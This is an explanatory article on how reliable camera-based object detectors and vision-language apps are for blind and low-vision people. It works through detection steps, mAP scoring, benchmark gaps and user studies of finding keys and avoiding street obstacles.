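# Object recognition for blind people: how reliable camera-based detectors are in cluttered homes and streets

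## What blind people ask of a camera, and how an object detector answers

Camera-based object recognition is software that names, and often locates, the things in front of a camera. Blind and low-vision people (people with no sight, or with too little for everyday visual tasks) use it through a phone app or a pair of camera glasses that speaks the result aloud. Developers have trained and scored most of this software on pictures that sighted people took, and it does well on them. Whether it is also reliable for a blind person depends a good deal on what that person wants from the camera.

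A blind person might use a camera to find keys on a cluttered kitchen counter without feeling across the whole surface, or, when walking with a white cane, to learn about a barrier across the pavement before reaching it. The keys are small and half hidden, but the person looking for them can stand still, take another photo and lose only a few minutes. The barrier is big and easy to recognise, but the pedestrian is moving, and a warning is useful only before the cane hits the barrier.

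### What people use the camera for

The most detailed recent record of everyday use is in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision participants produced 551 entries, each using a phone app for two weeks that described a photo in one sentence and then answered follow-up questions. The most common goal was identifying something, such as a wine or a kind of apple, at 21% of entries, followed by reading text or numbers at 14%. Questions about whether something was there, or where it was, made up under 4%, and finding a way through a space made up 2.5%. Another 22% of entries gave no goal. Two thirds of all entries came from living spaces, either the participants' own or those of friends and family.

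The keys and the barrier may be more important uses than these numbers suggest. The researchers rightly told participants not to base critical decisions on the app's answers alone, which ruled out much of what a pedestrian would want. The app also worked from still photos. And participants were dissatisfied in 20% of entries where the goal was location, one of the highest rates for any goal, so some of them may have stopped asking.

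Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 American screen-reader users for *It's trained by non-disabled people* and found a similar split between naming a thing and finding it. Of those surveyed, 69% would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, and 64% would do so to identify an unknown item at home, but 55% leaned towards a human helper for finding a specific product in a shop. Everyone in the sample already used AI to describe images, so the figures leave out people who tried it and gave up.

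In interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people for *Sighted by Default* (2025), 13 described trouble with the last few metres of a journey, when the navigation app announces arrival but they still have to find the right shop among twenty. Nine had trouble finding particular products or the fine detail on a label. Ten said that delay in a changing scene could lead to failure or injury, and one wanted obstacle warnings precise to half a second.

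Blind people wanted these things before the software existed. VizWiz, a research system from around 2010, sent a blind person's photo and question to sighted helpers, whose answers often came late. Aira, a paid service, connects the caller by video with a trained human agent. Nguyen and colleagues studied 10,022 Aira calls (cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues) and found that people called for help with reading, shopping and social events.

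### One photo, step by step

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a name, a box showing where it is and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the person in the kitchen photographs the counter, and the detector's vocabulary, the set of names it can return, includes "keys".

The program first shrinks the photo to a fixed size, so small objects lose detail. In a photo that spans two metres of counter, a bunch of keys eight centimetres across takes up 4% of the width. If the image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a common input size, the keys are about 26 pixels wide. *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of 108 studies by Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), describes a low-cost system with an input size of 300 pixels, at which the keys are 12 pixels wide. A neural network then turns the pixels into a grid of numbers that summarise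 the edges, textures and outlines in each patch of the picture.

The detector uses this grid to produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Designs differ in how they do this. The R-CNN program of 2014 picked out roughly 2,000 regions that might hold something and ran the network on each one separately, which was slow. Its successor, Faster R-CNN, trained part of the network to propose the regions. The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") skips the proposal stage and predicts boxes and names together in a single pass. YOLO models dominate research on aids for blind people, mainly because they are fast, but also because of their accuracy. Zandi and colleagues cite a comparison in which a YOLO model outperformed an R-CNN model outdoors, and the R-CNN model struggled to locate several objects at once in cluttered scenes.

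The detector gives each box a score for every name in its vocabulary. The box around the keys might score 0.62 for "keys", 0.21 for "bottle opener" and 0.08 for "spoon". The detector then labels the box with the highest-scoring name, "keys", and reports 0.62 as its confidence score.

By now the keys probably have several boxes, each a few pixels off from the next. The program usually removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box with the same label that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 26 × 26 pixels, one shifted 5 pixels to the side, share 21 × 26 = 546 pixels and together cover 676 + 676 − 546 = 806, so their overlap is 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program deletes the box with the lower score.

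Clutter can cause errors in this step. If the spare keys lie half on top of the first set, the two sets may overlap as much as duplicate detections would, and the program deletes one of the detections. Some newer detectors don't need this step because they learn in training to make exactly one prediction for each object. DETR, from 2020, works this way, and YOLOv10 does the same with a different training method.

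Most of the remaining boxes have low confidence scores, and the user hears only about objects that score at or above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the user hears about the keys. With a threshold of 0.7, the user doesn't, even though the detector found the keys and labelled them correctly. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between more missed objects and more false reports.

Finally the program turns boxes into speech. Many systems divide the picture into left, centre and right and announce the part where the box falls. Distance is harder with a single camera. A common method assumes a real height for each kind of object and computes

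distance = assumed height × focal length ÷ height of the box,

with the focal length and the box both in pixels. For a barrier with an assumed height of 1 metre, a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a box 300 pixels high, the answer is 5 metres. If the real barrier stands 1.2 metres tall, its box at that distance is 360 pixels high and the formula gives 4.2 metres. The pedestrian hears a figure that is off by most of a metre, with nothing wrong in the detection itself. Mean average precision, the standard benchmark score for detectors, grades the boxes, names and scores before the threshold and the speech come in, so a mistake of this sort never touches it.

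### One name, a list, or a paragraph

People easily confuse image classification with object detection, but an image classifier gives one name to the whole picture. SceneRecog, one of the systems in Zandi and colleagues' survey, sorts surroundings into types such as street, corridor and kitchen. Given a picture of the counter, it could correctly return "kitchen", but that would not help someone find the keys.

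A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text. It has no fixed list of object names, and it can describe where things are relative to each other, such as keys beside the fruit bowl, partly under an envelope. For most users this is a better answer than "keys, right". But the answer normally comes without a box to check it against or a confidence score for each object, so the app's developer has no simple threshold to raise when the answers are unreliable.

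The app in the diary study ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken. In 92% of entries, its first description contained nothing invented. It did worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 that the photo could have answered, it got 57% fully right, gave wholly or partly false answers to 22%, and declined to answer 11%. When text was too poor to read, it tended to give a confident reading anyway. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI, a popular app of this kind, often gave blind users long answers instead of the detail they wanted.

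Some prototypes now combine the two approaches. LLM-Glasses uses a detector to find objects, passes the results to GPT-4o to reason about the scene, and then signals the user through touch at the temples.

### Four ways to be wrong

Whatever the type of program, its mistakes about an object come down to four, and the cost of each depends on the task.

| Error | Keys on the counter | Barrier on the pavement |
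|---|---|---|
| Miss: the object is there and the program does not report it | The search moves to another room | The pedestrian walks on until the cane, or the body, meets it |
| False alarm: the program reports an object that is not there | A hand goes through the fruit bowl for nothing | A needless stop or detour |
| Mislabel: a real object gets the wrong name | The user picks up a bottle opener | "Bench" for "barrier"; the way round is much the same |
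| Right name, wrong place | The user searches the wrong end of the counter | "Barrier on the left", when it is on the right, steers the pedestrian into it |

With packaged goods, blind people need to know which product they are holding, and a wrong label does the most harm when it is nearly right. One respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey had an app identify a tin of pears as peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Another app identified green beans as spark plugs, which is technically a far worse error but much safer, because nobody would believe it.

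Errors about where things are deserve more attention than they get. The diary study contains only about twenty questions asking where something was, and the app gave false information in about a third of its answers to them. One participant who wanted to turn down the music in a car got the wrong position for the button. Tests on stored pictures also can't catch errors caused by the user moving. "Left" means the left of the photo, so if the user has turned the phone or taken a step since taking the picture, the answer can match the photo and still be wrong about the room.

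### The tools in late 2026

The recognition tools blind people have on their phones today are mostly vision-language models, sometimes alongside older, more specialised recognisers. In Garg and colleagues' March 2025 survey, 77% of respondents used Be My AI to identify products, 70% used Microsoft's Seeing AI, 29% used Ray-Ban Meta glasses and 12% used Google's Lookout.

Microsoft's Seeing AI, which dates from 2017, divides its functions into "channels". *VisionAId* (2026), a paper on a research app for Android, lists channels for short text, scenes, barcodes, people, colours and banknotes, and notes that the advanced functions depend on Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft names no model on the app's page, *Seeing AI*, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count the app among those that now use models like OpenAI's GPT-4V. Version 5.2 added richer image descriptions and questions about scanned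 documents after users had started asking for Be My AI instead, according to the technology trainer Redmond.

Lookout comes closest in function to the detector described above. In its Find mode, the user chooses a kind of object, moves the phone slowly around, and on most phones hears a direction and a distance. Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings* lists seven choices: cups, bottles and cans, tableware, vehicles, seating and tables, doors and windows, and the bathroom. The list does not include keys or barriers. The Explore mode, which announces whatever the camera passes over, is still in beta, and Google calls it less accurate than the other modes. According to *VisionAId*, these modes use small models that run on the phone and Google's Gemini models in the cloud.

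Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that began by connecting blind callers with sighted volunteers over video. The user takes a still photo, and the app sends it to OpenAI and returns a description. Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance* describes the model only as OpenAI's GPT, while *VisionAId* identifies it as GPT-4o. Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI* says the service does not support video, needs an internet connection and does not run on wearable devices. It also tells users not to rely on the service for medicines or other safety matters. Yet more than 45% of the people in Garg and colleagues' survey said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a medication label.

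Camera glasses leave the hands free, which matters a lot to someone holding a cane. Meta is giving 15,000 pairs of its Ray-Ban glasses to the charity Vision Ireland, enough to offer a pair to every blind or low-vision adult it supports (Ben, 2026, *15.000 Smart Glasses für Blinde und Sehbehinderte*). Wearers can ask Meta AI, a vision-language model in the cloud, about a sign or a package.

Google is moving towards live video too. Kay (2026), in *September Android Drop*, announced Guided vision, a mode of the Gemini Live assistant that uses the phone's camera feed and tells the user how to re-aim the phone. In an example in Android Authority's *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026), it leads someone to the oregano in a spice rack. This is like the keys task, but with objects that look even more alike, though a company's example is not a test. To reduce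 dependence on a connection, Envision (2026), another maker of apps for blind people, announced scene description and visual questions that run on the phone itself, using Google's Gemma 4 model.

In a footnote to the Guided vision announcement, Kay tells users not to rely on it for navigation or obstacle detection, which would include the barrier. Be My Eyes' exclusion of safety matters has much the same effect. Detectors that warn of things in the street are mainly research projects. Zandi and colleagues cite a review of 75 such navigation aids, none of which had got past the prototype stage.

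### What the cane and the guide dog already do

For a blind pedestrian who already uses a cane or guide dog, a camera is useful for what it adds. A cane lets its user immediately feel an obstacle, a kerb, a hole or a change of surface, and it is cheap and needs no battery. But it reaches only a pace or two ahead, and because it sweeps along the ground, it misses low signs, overhanging branches and barriers whose lowest rail is high enough for the cane to pass under.

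A guide dog works further ahead than a cane. It picks an open route, leads its handler around fixed and moving obstacles, and stops at crossings. But the supply of dogs is limited, and one large school estimates that it spends about $60,000 to breed, raise and train each one. Neither a cane nor a dog can read a sign, pick out the right entrance, or work out another route when construction blocks the usual one. Ultrasonic canes detect obstacles further away, and some also detect them at head height, usually alerting the user by vibrating the handle. They can signal that something is 80 centimetres away, but not what it is.

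A camera could name objects, read signs and give several metres of warning, but its audio makes it harder to hear the surroundings. Zandi and colleagues think the cane and the dog have outlasted many electronic alternatives partly because they leave the ears free for traffic and echoes. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Sighted by Default*, 14 wanted any audio to leave their ears uncovered.

The older aids also affect how much a camera's mistakes matter. If the camera misses a barrier that stands on the ground, the pedestrian is no worse off than before, provided they still sweep the cane as carefully as they did without the camera. If it misses a scaffolding pole at head height, the cane won't detect it either. At the kitchen counter, a person can easily find keys by touch if the camera misses them, but can't tell a tin of pears from a tin of peaches.

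## What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of photos in which people have marked the objects, along with a rule for comparing the detector's output with those marks. The standard benchmark for detectors is COCO (Common Objects in Context), and the standard score is mean average precision (mAP).

The COCO dataset was built for general computer vision research rather than for blind users. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of complex everyday scenes containing objects that a four-year-old would easily recognise. Crowd workers labelled 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images, mostly photos posted on Flickr. The detection test uses 80 of the original 91 kinds of object, including cups, chairs, cats, traffic lights and frisbees.

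### When a box counts as right

A detection counts as correct only if it has the right name and its box is close enough to the one a person drew. Benchmarks measure closeness by intersection over union (IoU), the same overlap measure that detectors use to delete duplicates.

If a person draws a 10 × 10 box around an object and the detector returns the same box 2 units too far to the right, the two boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their overlap is 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the minimum overlap is 0.5, but not if it is 0.75. COCO's scoring program uses ten minimums, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. This detection passes at four of them.

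Under this rule, an error of a few pixels matters most for small objects. The keys in the kitchen photo are 26 pixels across, so a box placed five pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.68. If the program shrinks the photo until the keys are 12 pixels across, the same five-pixel error gives an overlap of 0.41, and the detection counts as wrong at all ten levels. A barrier's box that is 300 pixels high can be five pixels too low and still have an overlap of 0.97. Researchers therefore often give separate scores by size. *DERA* (2026), a paper on spotting prohibited items in X-ray scans, uses the standard bands. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, large ones cover at least 96 × 96, and medium ones fall between. The keys are small and the barrier is probably large, so the headline score, which mixes all sizes, is a poor guide to how well a detector finds either one.

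In one respect, the benchmark's rule for how accurately a detector must place its box around an object is stricter than a blind user needs. Someone who hears "keys, right" and reaches out will find the keys even if the box is off by a fifth of its width.

### Average precision, worked through

Precision is the share of the reported objects that are there and correctly named. Recall is the share of the objects present that the program reports. A program can easily get high precision but low recall by reporting only the object with the highest confidence score, or high recall but low precision by reporting everything it can. Average precision combines the two over the whole range of confidence cutoffs between these extremes.

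Suppose a small set of test photos contains four cups, and the detector returns five boxes labelled "cup". The scoring program sorts the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score and marks each one right or wrong in that order. Each real cup can match only one box, so a second box on the same cup counts as wrong.

| Rank | Confidence score | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
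| 1 | 0.91 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.62 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each cup accounts for a quarter of the recall, so it adds to the score 0.25 times the precision at the rank where the detector found it. The two cups at the top of the list add 0.25 × 1.00 each, the cup at rank 4 adds 0.25 × 0.75, and the cup the detector missed adds nothing. The total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69.

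COCO's program calculates this slightly differently. The copy of its code in EasyCV, an open-source software library, averages the precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall from 0 to 1, using the best precision available at each level or any higher one. In this example, the precision is 1.00 at 51 levels, 0.75 at 25 and zero at 25, so the average is again 0.69.

To get mAP, the program repeats the calculation for all 80 classes at all ten overlap levels and averages the 800 results. Suppose the cup at rank 1 is the one with the badly placed box, overlapping by 0.67, and the other boxes fit perfectly. At overlap levels of 0.70 and above, that box counts as wrong, and average precision falls to 0.25. The average over the ten levels is 0.43, although a user would hear no difference.

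A detector's mAP, which researchers usually multiply by 100, does not correspond directly to anything a user would experience. A score of 66 does not mean that the detector finds 66% of objects or that it is right 66% of the time.

### The best scores so far

The best published scores are about 66.1. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports 66.1 on COCO's validation photos, or 65.6 without running each photo at several sizes. Codesota's leaderboard tracker, *Computer Vision · Object Detection · COCO*, ranks a commercial system called ScyllaNet first, with 66.12. On the official test server, CodaLab's *COCO Detection Challenge (Bounding Box)*, the top three entries were tied at 0.66 in October 2025.

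In Codesota's list of records, the top score rose from 37.4 in 2015, set by Faster R-CNN, to 63.3 by March 2023, but the next two and a half years added less than three points. *DINOv3* describes performance on benchmarks like COCO as "mostly saturated". Inconsistent labels probably explain part of the remaining gap to 100, since two people will not draw a box around the same half-hidden chair in the same place, and the strictest overlap levels leave little room for such differences.

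The detectors that hold benchmark records are different from the ones on a blind person's phone. DINOv3's image network has about 7 billion parameters and takes photos at a resolution of 2,048 pixels, while assistive prototypes commonly use 300 or 640. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) gives scores from 40.9 to 57.5 for a current family of fast detectors, which are more similar to the programs that research aids use.

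### What the average hides

Each class counts equally towards mAP, so strong classes can make up for weak ones. *Class-wise LoRA Anchoring for Continual Post-Training of Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives results by class for Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which searches for any object that someone names in words. Before any further training, it averaged 47.4 on COCO. It scored 80.8 for cats and 78.4 for aeroplanes, but 17.8 for handbags, 12.3 for books, 10.8 for hair driers and 9.5 for dining tables. Some of the low scores may come from the labelling, because a full bookshelf could reasonably get one box or thirty. Even so, a blind person is more likely to need help finding a handbag than an aeroplane, and the detector would be poor at that despite its respectable average.

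A detector can even stop recognizing a whole class without much effect on its total score. If it scored 60 on handbags and then stopped finding them, its mAP would drop by 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 of a point. DINOv3 would lose its record with that drop, since it leads the next detector in its comparison by only 0.1. But someone comparing its scores before and after, 66.1 and 65.4, would conclude that the two versions were about equally good.

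An open-vocabulary detector's score also depends on the words used to name the objects. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) tested the same detectors on the same photos with different names for the objects. For Grounding DINO's five most sensitive classes, which included traffic lights, stepladders and pillows, the choice of words changed the score by 50 to 65 points, though these figures are uncertain for classes that appear in few photos. Broader words also lowered scores on average. Another detector, OWLv2, averaged 79 at the 0.5 overlap level when the COCO objects had equivalent names, and 30 when they had more general ones. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a search for a general category may correctly return other members of it, which are then counted as wrong. But people do say "bag" when they mean a handbag, and a benchmark score normally depends on wording that researchers chose.

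Average precision also covers every threshold, whereas a product uses one. With a threshold of 0.5, the user in the cup example hears about four cups, three of them real, and misses one real cup. With a threshold of 0.7, the user hears about two real cups and misses two. Average precision is 0.69 either way, because it is calculated from the whole list of detections.

The wrong box at rank 5 did not lower the detector's score, because it came after the last correct one. Another thousand wrong boxes below it would not have lowered the score either. A detector can therefore have a very good mAP even if most of the boxes it reports are wrong. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of that detector family, includes a table in which a large detector called RF-DETR-XXL has an mAP of 59.9 but an F1 of only 15.3%. F1 combines precision P and recall R at one threshold, as 2PR ÷ (P + R). If the detector had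 found 95% of the objects, an F1 of 15.3% would mean that about 8% of its reports were right, or eleven wrong boxes for every correct one. Someone probably calculated F1 over nearly every candidate box, at a threshold no product would use, and the detector would probably do far better at a sensible one. But its mAP doesn't show what that threshold is, or how well the detector performs there.

The mAP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If a developer halved every score in the cup example, the mAP would not change, but an app with a threshold of 0.5 would report nothing. Checking whether a score of 0.8 means that the program is right 80% of the time requires a separate test of calibration.

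Researchers in other fields do publish figures for a working threshold. In *Beyond Classification*, Banerjee (2026) tested detectors that look for dividing cells in images of tissue. He or she chose each threshold on separate validation data, then reported precision and recall at that threshold. One detector had a precision of 0.80 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.83) and a recall of 0.71 (0.67 to 0.74), so a pathologist can expect it to miss about three dividing cells in ten and about a fifth of its reports to be wrong. A blind person could plan around figures like these for keys or barriers, which is hard to do with an mAP.

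Mean average precision (mAP) gives the same weight to mistakes that do very different amounts of harm. Missing a traffic light lowers the score as much as missing a frisbee if the two classes have the same number of examples. A mislabeled object counts as two errors, a miss for the correct class and a false alarm for the wrong one, and mistaking pears for peaches counts the same as mistaking green beans for spark plugs. A detector that gained ten points on giraffes and lost eight on traffic lights would have a higher mAP.

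### From a high score to a reliable aid

Developers rarely spell out why a good benchmark score should make a tool reliable for a blind person. A reconstruction of the argument starts from the fact that the detector scores well and needs five further premises:

1. The test's object list covers what the user needs.
2. The test photos resemble the photos the user takes.
3. Naming objects in still images amounts to doing the user's task.
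4. The score reflects the mistakes that hurt, and the system signals when it may be wrong.
5. The user catches the mistakes that remain.

If all five hold, we can reasonably conclude that the detector will be a reliable aid. If any one fails, the score may still accurately describe the detector's performance on COCO, but it no longer supports that conclusion.

A benchmark's object list is the easiest part to check. COCO's 80 classes include neither keys nor barriers, so a COCO score doesn't measure how well a detector recognizes them.

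It is harder to judge whether benchmark photos are similar enough to those blind people take, and the evidence is mixed. *DINOv3* also reports results on COCO-O, a set with the same kinds of object as COCO in unusual images, such as paintings, cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather. Most detectors score much lower on COCO-O than on COCO, but DINOv3 scored 66.4, no worse than on COCO. That is 36.8 points above what its COCO score would normally predict, so an ordinary detector with the same COCO score would be expected to get about 30. The best current systems can therefore cope with large changes in style, but a good COCO score does not guarantee this. COCO-O does not test photos taken by someone who could not see the screen.

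Naming an object helps a blind person do a task only if the answer arrives in time and in a form they can act on. Zandi and colleagues describe a smart cane that identified objects indoors with 95% accuracy but took 4.82 seconds to do it. A pedestrian walking at an ordinary speed of a little over a metre a second would be more than five metres further on by then. For someone at a kitchen counter, the same delay would be an annoyance.

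For the reasons above, the calculation of mAP most directly undermines the premise about harm. mAP doesn't measure the other half of that premise, that the system signals when it may be wrong. A detector could rank its detections perfectly and still give its user no warning, because most apps speak the object's name and leave out the confidence score.

A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if the user can catch them. A fairly poor detector could help someone find keys, which they can check by touch, while a much better one might still not be good enough to tell apart two tins of fruit that feel the same. The same score can justify relying on a detector for one task but not another, so a single score isn't enough to describe how useful it is.

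mAP is useful for ranking detectors, because one that scores much higher on COCO will probably do better elsewhere too. A developer choosing between a YOLO26 model that scores 41 and one that scores 57 should expect the stronger one to make fewer mistakes in a kitchen, provided the phone can run it fast enough. But a pedestrian needs to know whether the chosen detector is good enough to rely on, and a ranking doesn't show that.

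### How developers test assistive prototypes

Developers could avoid most of this argument by measuring how well blind people do the task with the finished tool, but few do. Of the 22 complete systems that Zandi and colleagues compare, only five have reported tests with participants confirmed to be blind or to have low vision. One person tried a sixth, the phone-based DeepNAVI, but it is unclear from the paper whether that person was blind. Zandi and colleagues looked for user tests by searching each paper for related words, so they may have missed some, and the 22 systems are a selection from the 108 studies they reviewed. Even so, they would have to have missed many tests to change the conclusion that such testing is rare.

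The five studies had 82 participants, with a median of 12 per study. Of these, 58 were blind or had low vision and 21 were sighted people wearing blindfolds. The blindfolded participants have not had years of practice getting around by cane, touch and sound, so they may fail where a blind person would cope, or trust a prompt that a blind person would question.

Among the better studies, Gao and colleagues had 12 blind and visually impaired volunteers use camera glasses over seven months, the longest test in the group. Bai and colleagues recruited ten totally blind and ten partially sighted participants, with no blindfolded stand-ins. Tests with people can also reveal problems that no set of photos would. Silva and Wimalaratne built a belt that signals obstacles by vibration, and their ten testers became confused in crowded places when several of its motors went off at once. A more accurate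 detector could make the belt worse in such places, because it would find more people for the belt to warn about.

Most of the other systems come with an accuracy figure, but these figures cannot be compared with one another. One phone app, Obs-tackle, runs a very small YOLO network and has an mAP of 92.3, far above the COCO record. That score does not show that the app outperforms DINOv3, because it was measured on different photos, taken outdoors in daylight. The app did worse in low light, in rain and when the camera moved. Other groups have also built their own test sets, including one with 20 object classes, one with 7,600 images of obstacles and one with eight types of walking surface. Zandi and colleagues found no public leaderboard for comparing navigation systems for blind people, and they cite a review in which only about one paper in seven published its data.

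Some of the figures don't measure accuracy. The reported results for one system based on the DETR detector include a confidence score of 99%. That score is the program's own estimate of how likely its detections are to be correct, and a wrong detection can also score 99%.

Zandi and colleagues also found that none of the 108 studies specified how its system would behave when it failed, even though a missed obstacle can injure someone.

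### What fifty photos can show

*VisionAssist* (Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) reports a test that is closer to a blind person's needs than COCO but too small to support firm conclusions. The paper describes a phone app with a mode for finding things. The user names an object, and the app sends the name and a photo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model from 2025. The model replies in at most two sentences, stating whether the object is visible and in which part of the picture. An answer takes two to four seconds over Wi-Fi.

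Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera tested this mode with ten objects in a home and an office: a mouse, a pen, a cup, a keyboard, a bottle, a phone, keys, a book, glasses and a remote control. They took five photos of each from different angles. The app identified and located the right object in 42 of the 50 photos, or 84%. The test's objects, which include keys, and its settings are much more relevant to the kitchen counter than COCO's.

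Chance plays a large part in a test of only 50 photos. An app that succeeds on 42 of them could plausibly have a true success rate of 75% or 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, is roughly 72 to 92%. At the bottom of that range the app fails more than one time in four, and at the top about one time in twelve. Narrowing the estimate to within three points either way would take about 575 photos.

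Even that assumes each photo is an independent trial. These were five shots of each of the same ten objects, in two places, so if one cup is hard to recognise or one room is badly lit, the detector is likely to fail on several photos together. If the correlation between photos of the same object were 0.3, for example, the 50 photos would carry as much information as about 23 independent ones (50 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 22.7), and the interval would widen to roughly 64 to 94%.

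The app failed on eight of the ten objects in exactly one of their five photos, and it never failed on the phone or the remote control. Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera attribute most of the failures to clutter or low light. This suggests that the difficulty lay more in the scene than in the object. If so, the 84% depends heavily on how many difficult scenes the test included. Suppose ten of the photos were cluttered or dark, and six of the eight failures were among them. The app would have succeeded in 38 of the 40 easy photos, or 95%, but in only four of the ten hard ones. The paper doesn't give the real split, which a person with a cluttered counter would want to know.

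The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera describe photographing each object and then asking for it, so the object was always present. The 84% therefore measures recall. It doesn't show how often the app would report keys on a counter that had none, a common situation for someone checking room after room for lost keys. No blind or low-vision people took part, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

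For keys, the app was right in four out of five photos. By the same calculation, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

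## Objects the detector was never taught

A detector trained only on COCO's 80 classes cannot identify a barrier, however large and well lit, because "barrier" is not one of them. It either reports nothing or gives the barrier the closest name it has, such as "bench". If it reports nothing, a blind pedestrian cannot tell from the detector whether the pavement is blocked or clear.

A detector can also have an object in its vocabulary and still have learned it badly. Handbags are a COCO class, yet Grounding DINO does badly on them. A developer can find a missing name by reading the list of names, and recall for that object is zero at every threshold. When the name is there but the detector had too few good examples of the object, recall is low but not zero. Lowering the threshold then recovers some of the misses but causes more false alarms, and only a test on photos of that object will show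 how bad the problem is.

A benchmark's per-class scores show which classes a detector learned badly, but they leave out any object that nobody labelled. To check whether the benchmark covers what blind people need, one has to start from a list of what they need.

### Ninety objects on a blind pedestrian's way

*Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) lists about 80 kinds of object that matter to blind and low-vision people getting about on foot. Two researchers watched 21 public YouTube and Vimeo videos of blind and low-vision people travelling, and noted every object that changed the person's course, tripped them, or gave them information by touch or sound. They also noted objects that would be dangerous to misidentify, such as an escalator labelled as stairs.

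They then read the list to a focus group of two blind people, two people with low vision and two sighted people who knew non-visual travel well. In about an hour, the group removed redundant items and added others, including doorways, cobblestones and moving walkways, which brought the total to 90.

The list is useful largely because of how it sorts the objects. A white cane will probably find fire hydrants, poles, bins and walls. It is less likely to find closed pavements, barrier posts, low barrier stumps, fold-out signs and benches, and it finds train tracks too late to help. Overhanging branches, which the cane misses, form their own group, called "objects that pick you before you pick them". Another group covers things that should not be on the pavement, such as hoses, parked maintenance vehicles and snow.

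*A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same study, includes more of the group's comments. Bicycles mattered a great deal to participants because they are quiet, and lifts mattered more than escalators, which are easier to find. Participants did not want reports of cars driving on the road, litter smaller than four inches, or anything already within reach of the cane. A sighted participant wanted a warning about hoses, but two blind participants said that the cane would find the hose and that they would rather the program skipped it.

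Islam and colleagues compared the list of 90 objects with eight datasets that researchers commonly use to train and test vision models, including COCO, ImageNet and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images with 66 kinds of outdoor object. Most of the 90 appear in few or none of the datasets. The team singled out nine as most significant because missing them can injure someone and a cane gives little protection against them. Only three of the nine appear in any of the datasets.

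Some entries would be hard to add even with unlimited labelling. A wet surface has no clear edges to draw a box around, and to identify an "uncontrolled crossing", the detector would have to determine that the crossing has no signal.

The list is based on one session with six people, who can't represent all blind pedestrians, and on videos of mostly skilled travellers, whose needs may differ from a beginner's. It also covers only travel, so it leaves out objects such as keys, medicine bottles and tins of fruit.

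### Seven models and the ninety objects

To test models on these objects, Islam and colleagues took still frames from 31 segments of the videos and marked which of the 90 objects each frame contained. At least two researchers labelled each segment independently, then resolved any disagreements. The team ran seven models on the frames and checked whether each model reported the right objects, but not whether it located them correctly. Locating an object is harder than recognising that it is present, so the results slightly overstate how well the models would find things.

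The last column of the table, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of false reports a model makes for every 100 objects in the frames.

| Model | Names it can return, out of 90 | Precision | Recall | False reports per 100 objects present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 12 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 12 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 12 |
| HRNet V2 | 15 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 25 |
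| RAM | 54 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 6 |
| GPV-1 | 90 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 274 |
| BLIP | 90 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 163 |

YOLOv7 is almost always right when it reports an object, with a precision of 0.94, but it misses most of the objects present. Of every 100, it names 16 correctly and misses 84, and it reports one that is not there. Its precision would look excellent in a product description, yet a user could walk with it for a week without a false alarm while it missed most of the objects on the list.

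The 12 names it shares with the list are probably those in COCO: person, bicycle, dog, car, bus, motorcycle, traffic light, stop sign, fire hydrant, bench, chair and table. The participants' priorities included bicycles and dogs, but they had asked not to hear about cars on the road, and people can find a fire hydrant with a cane. Only the bench belongs to the three groups of objects that the researchers considered most significant.

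BLIP, an early vision-language model, could answer about all 90 objects because the researchers asked it "Is there object X in the scene?" for each one. For every 100 objects present, it detected 83 but also answered yes about 163 that were not there, so two in three of its yeses were wrong. At these rates, if a frame showed ten of the 90 objects, BLIP would list about 25, of which eight would be right, and a pedestrian could not tell which eight.

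HRNet V2 and BLIP have almost the same F1, 0.48, although one misses most objects and the other mostly reports objects that aren't there. F1 weights these two kinds of error equally, so it hides the difference a user would notice first.

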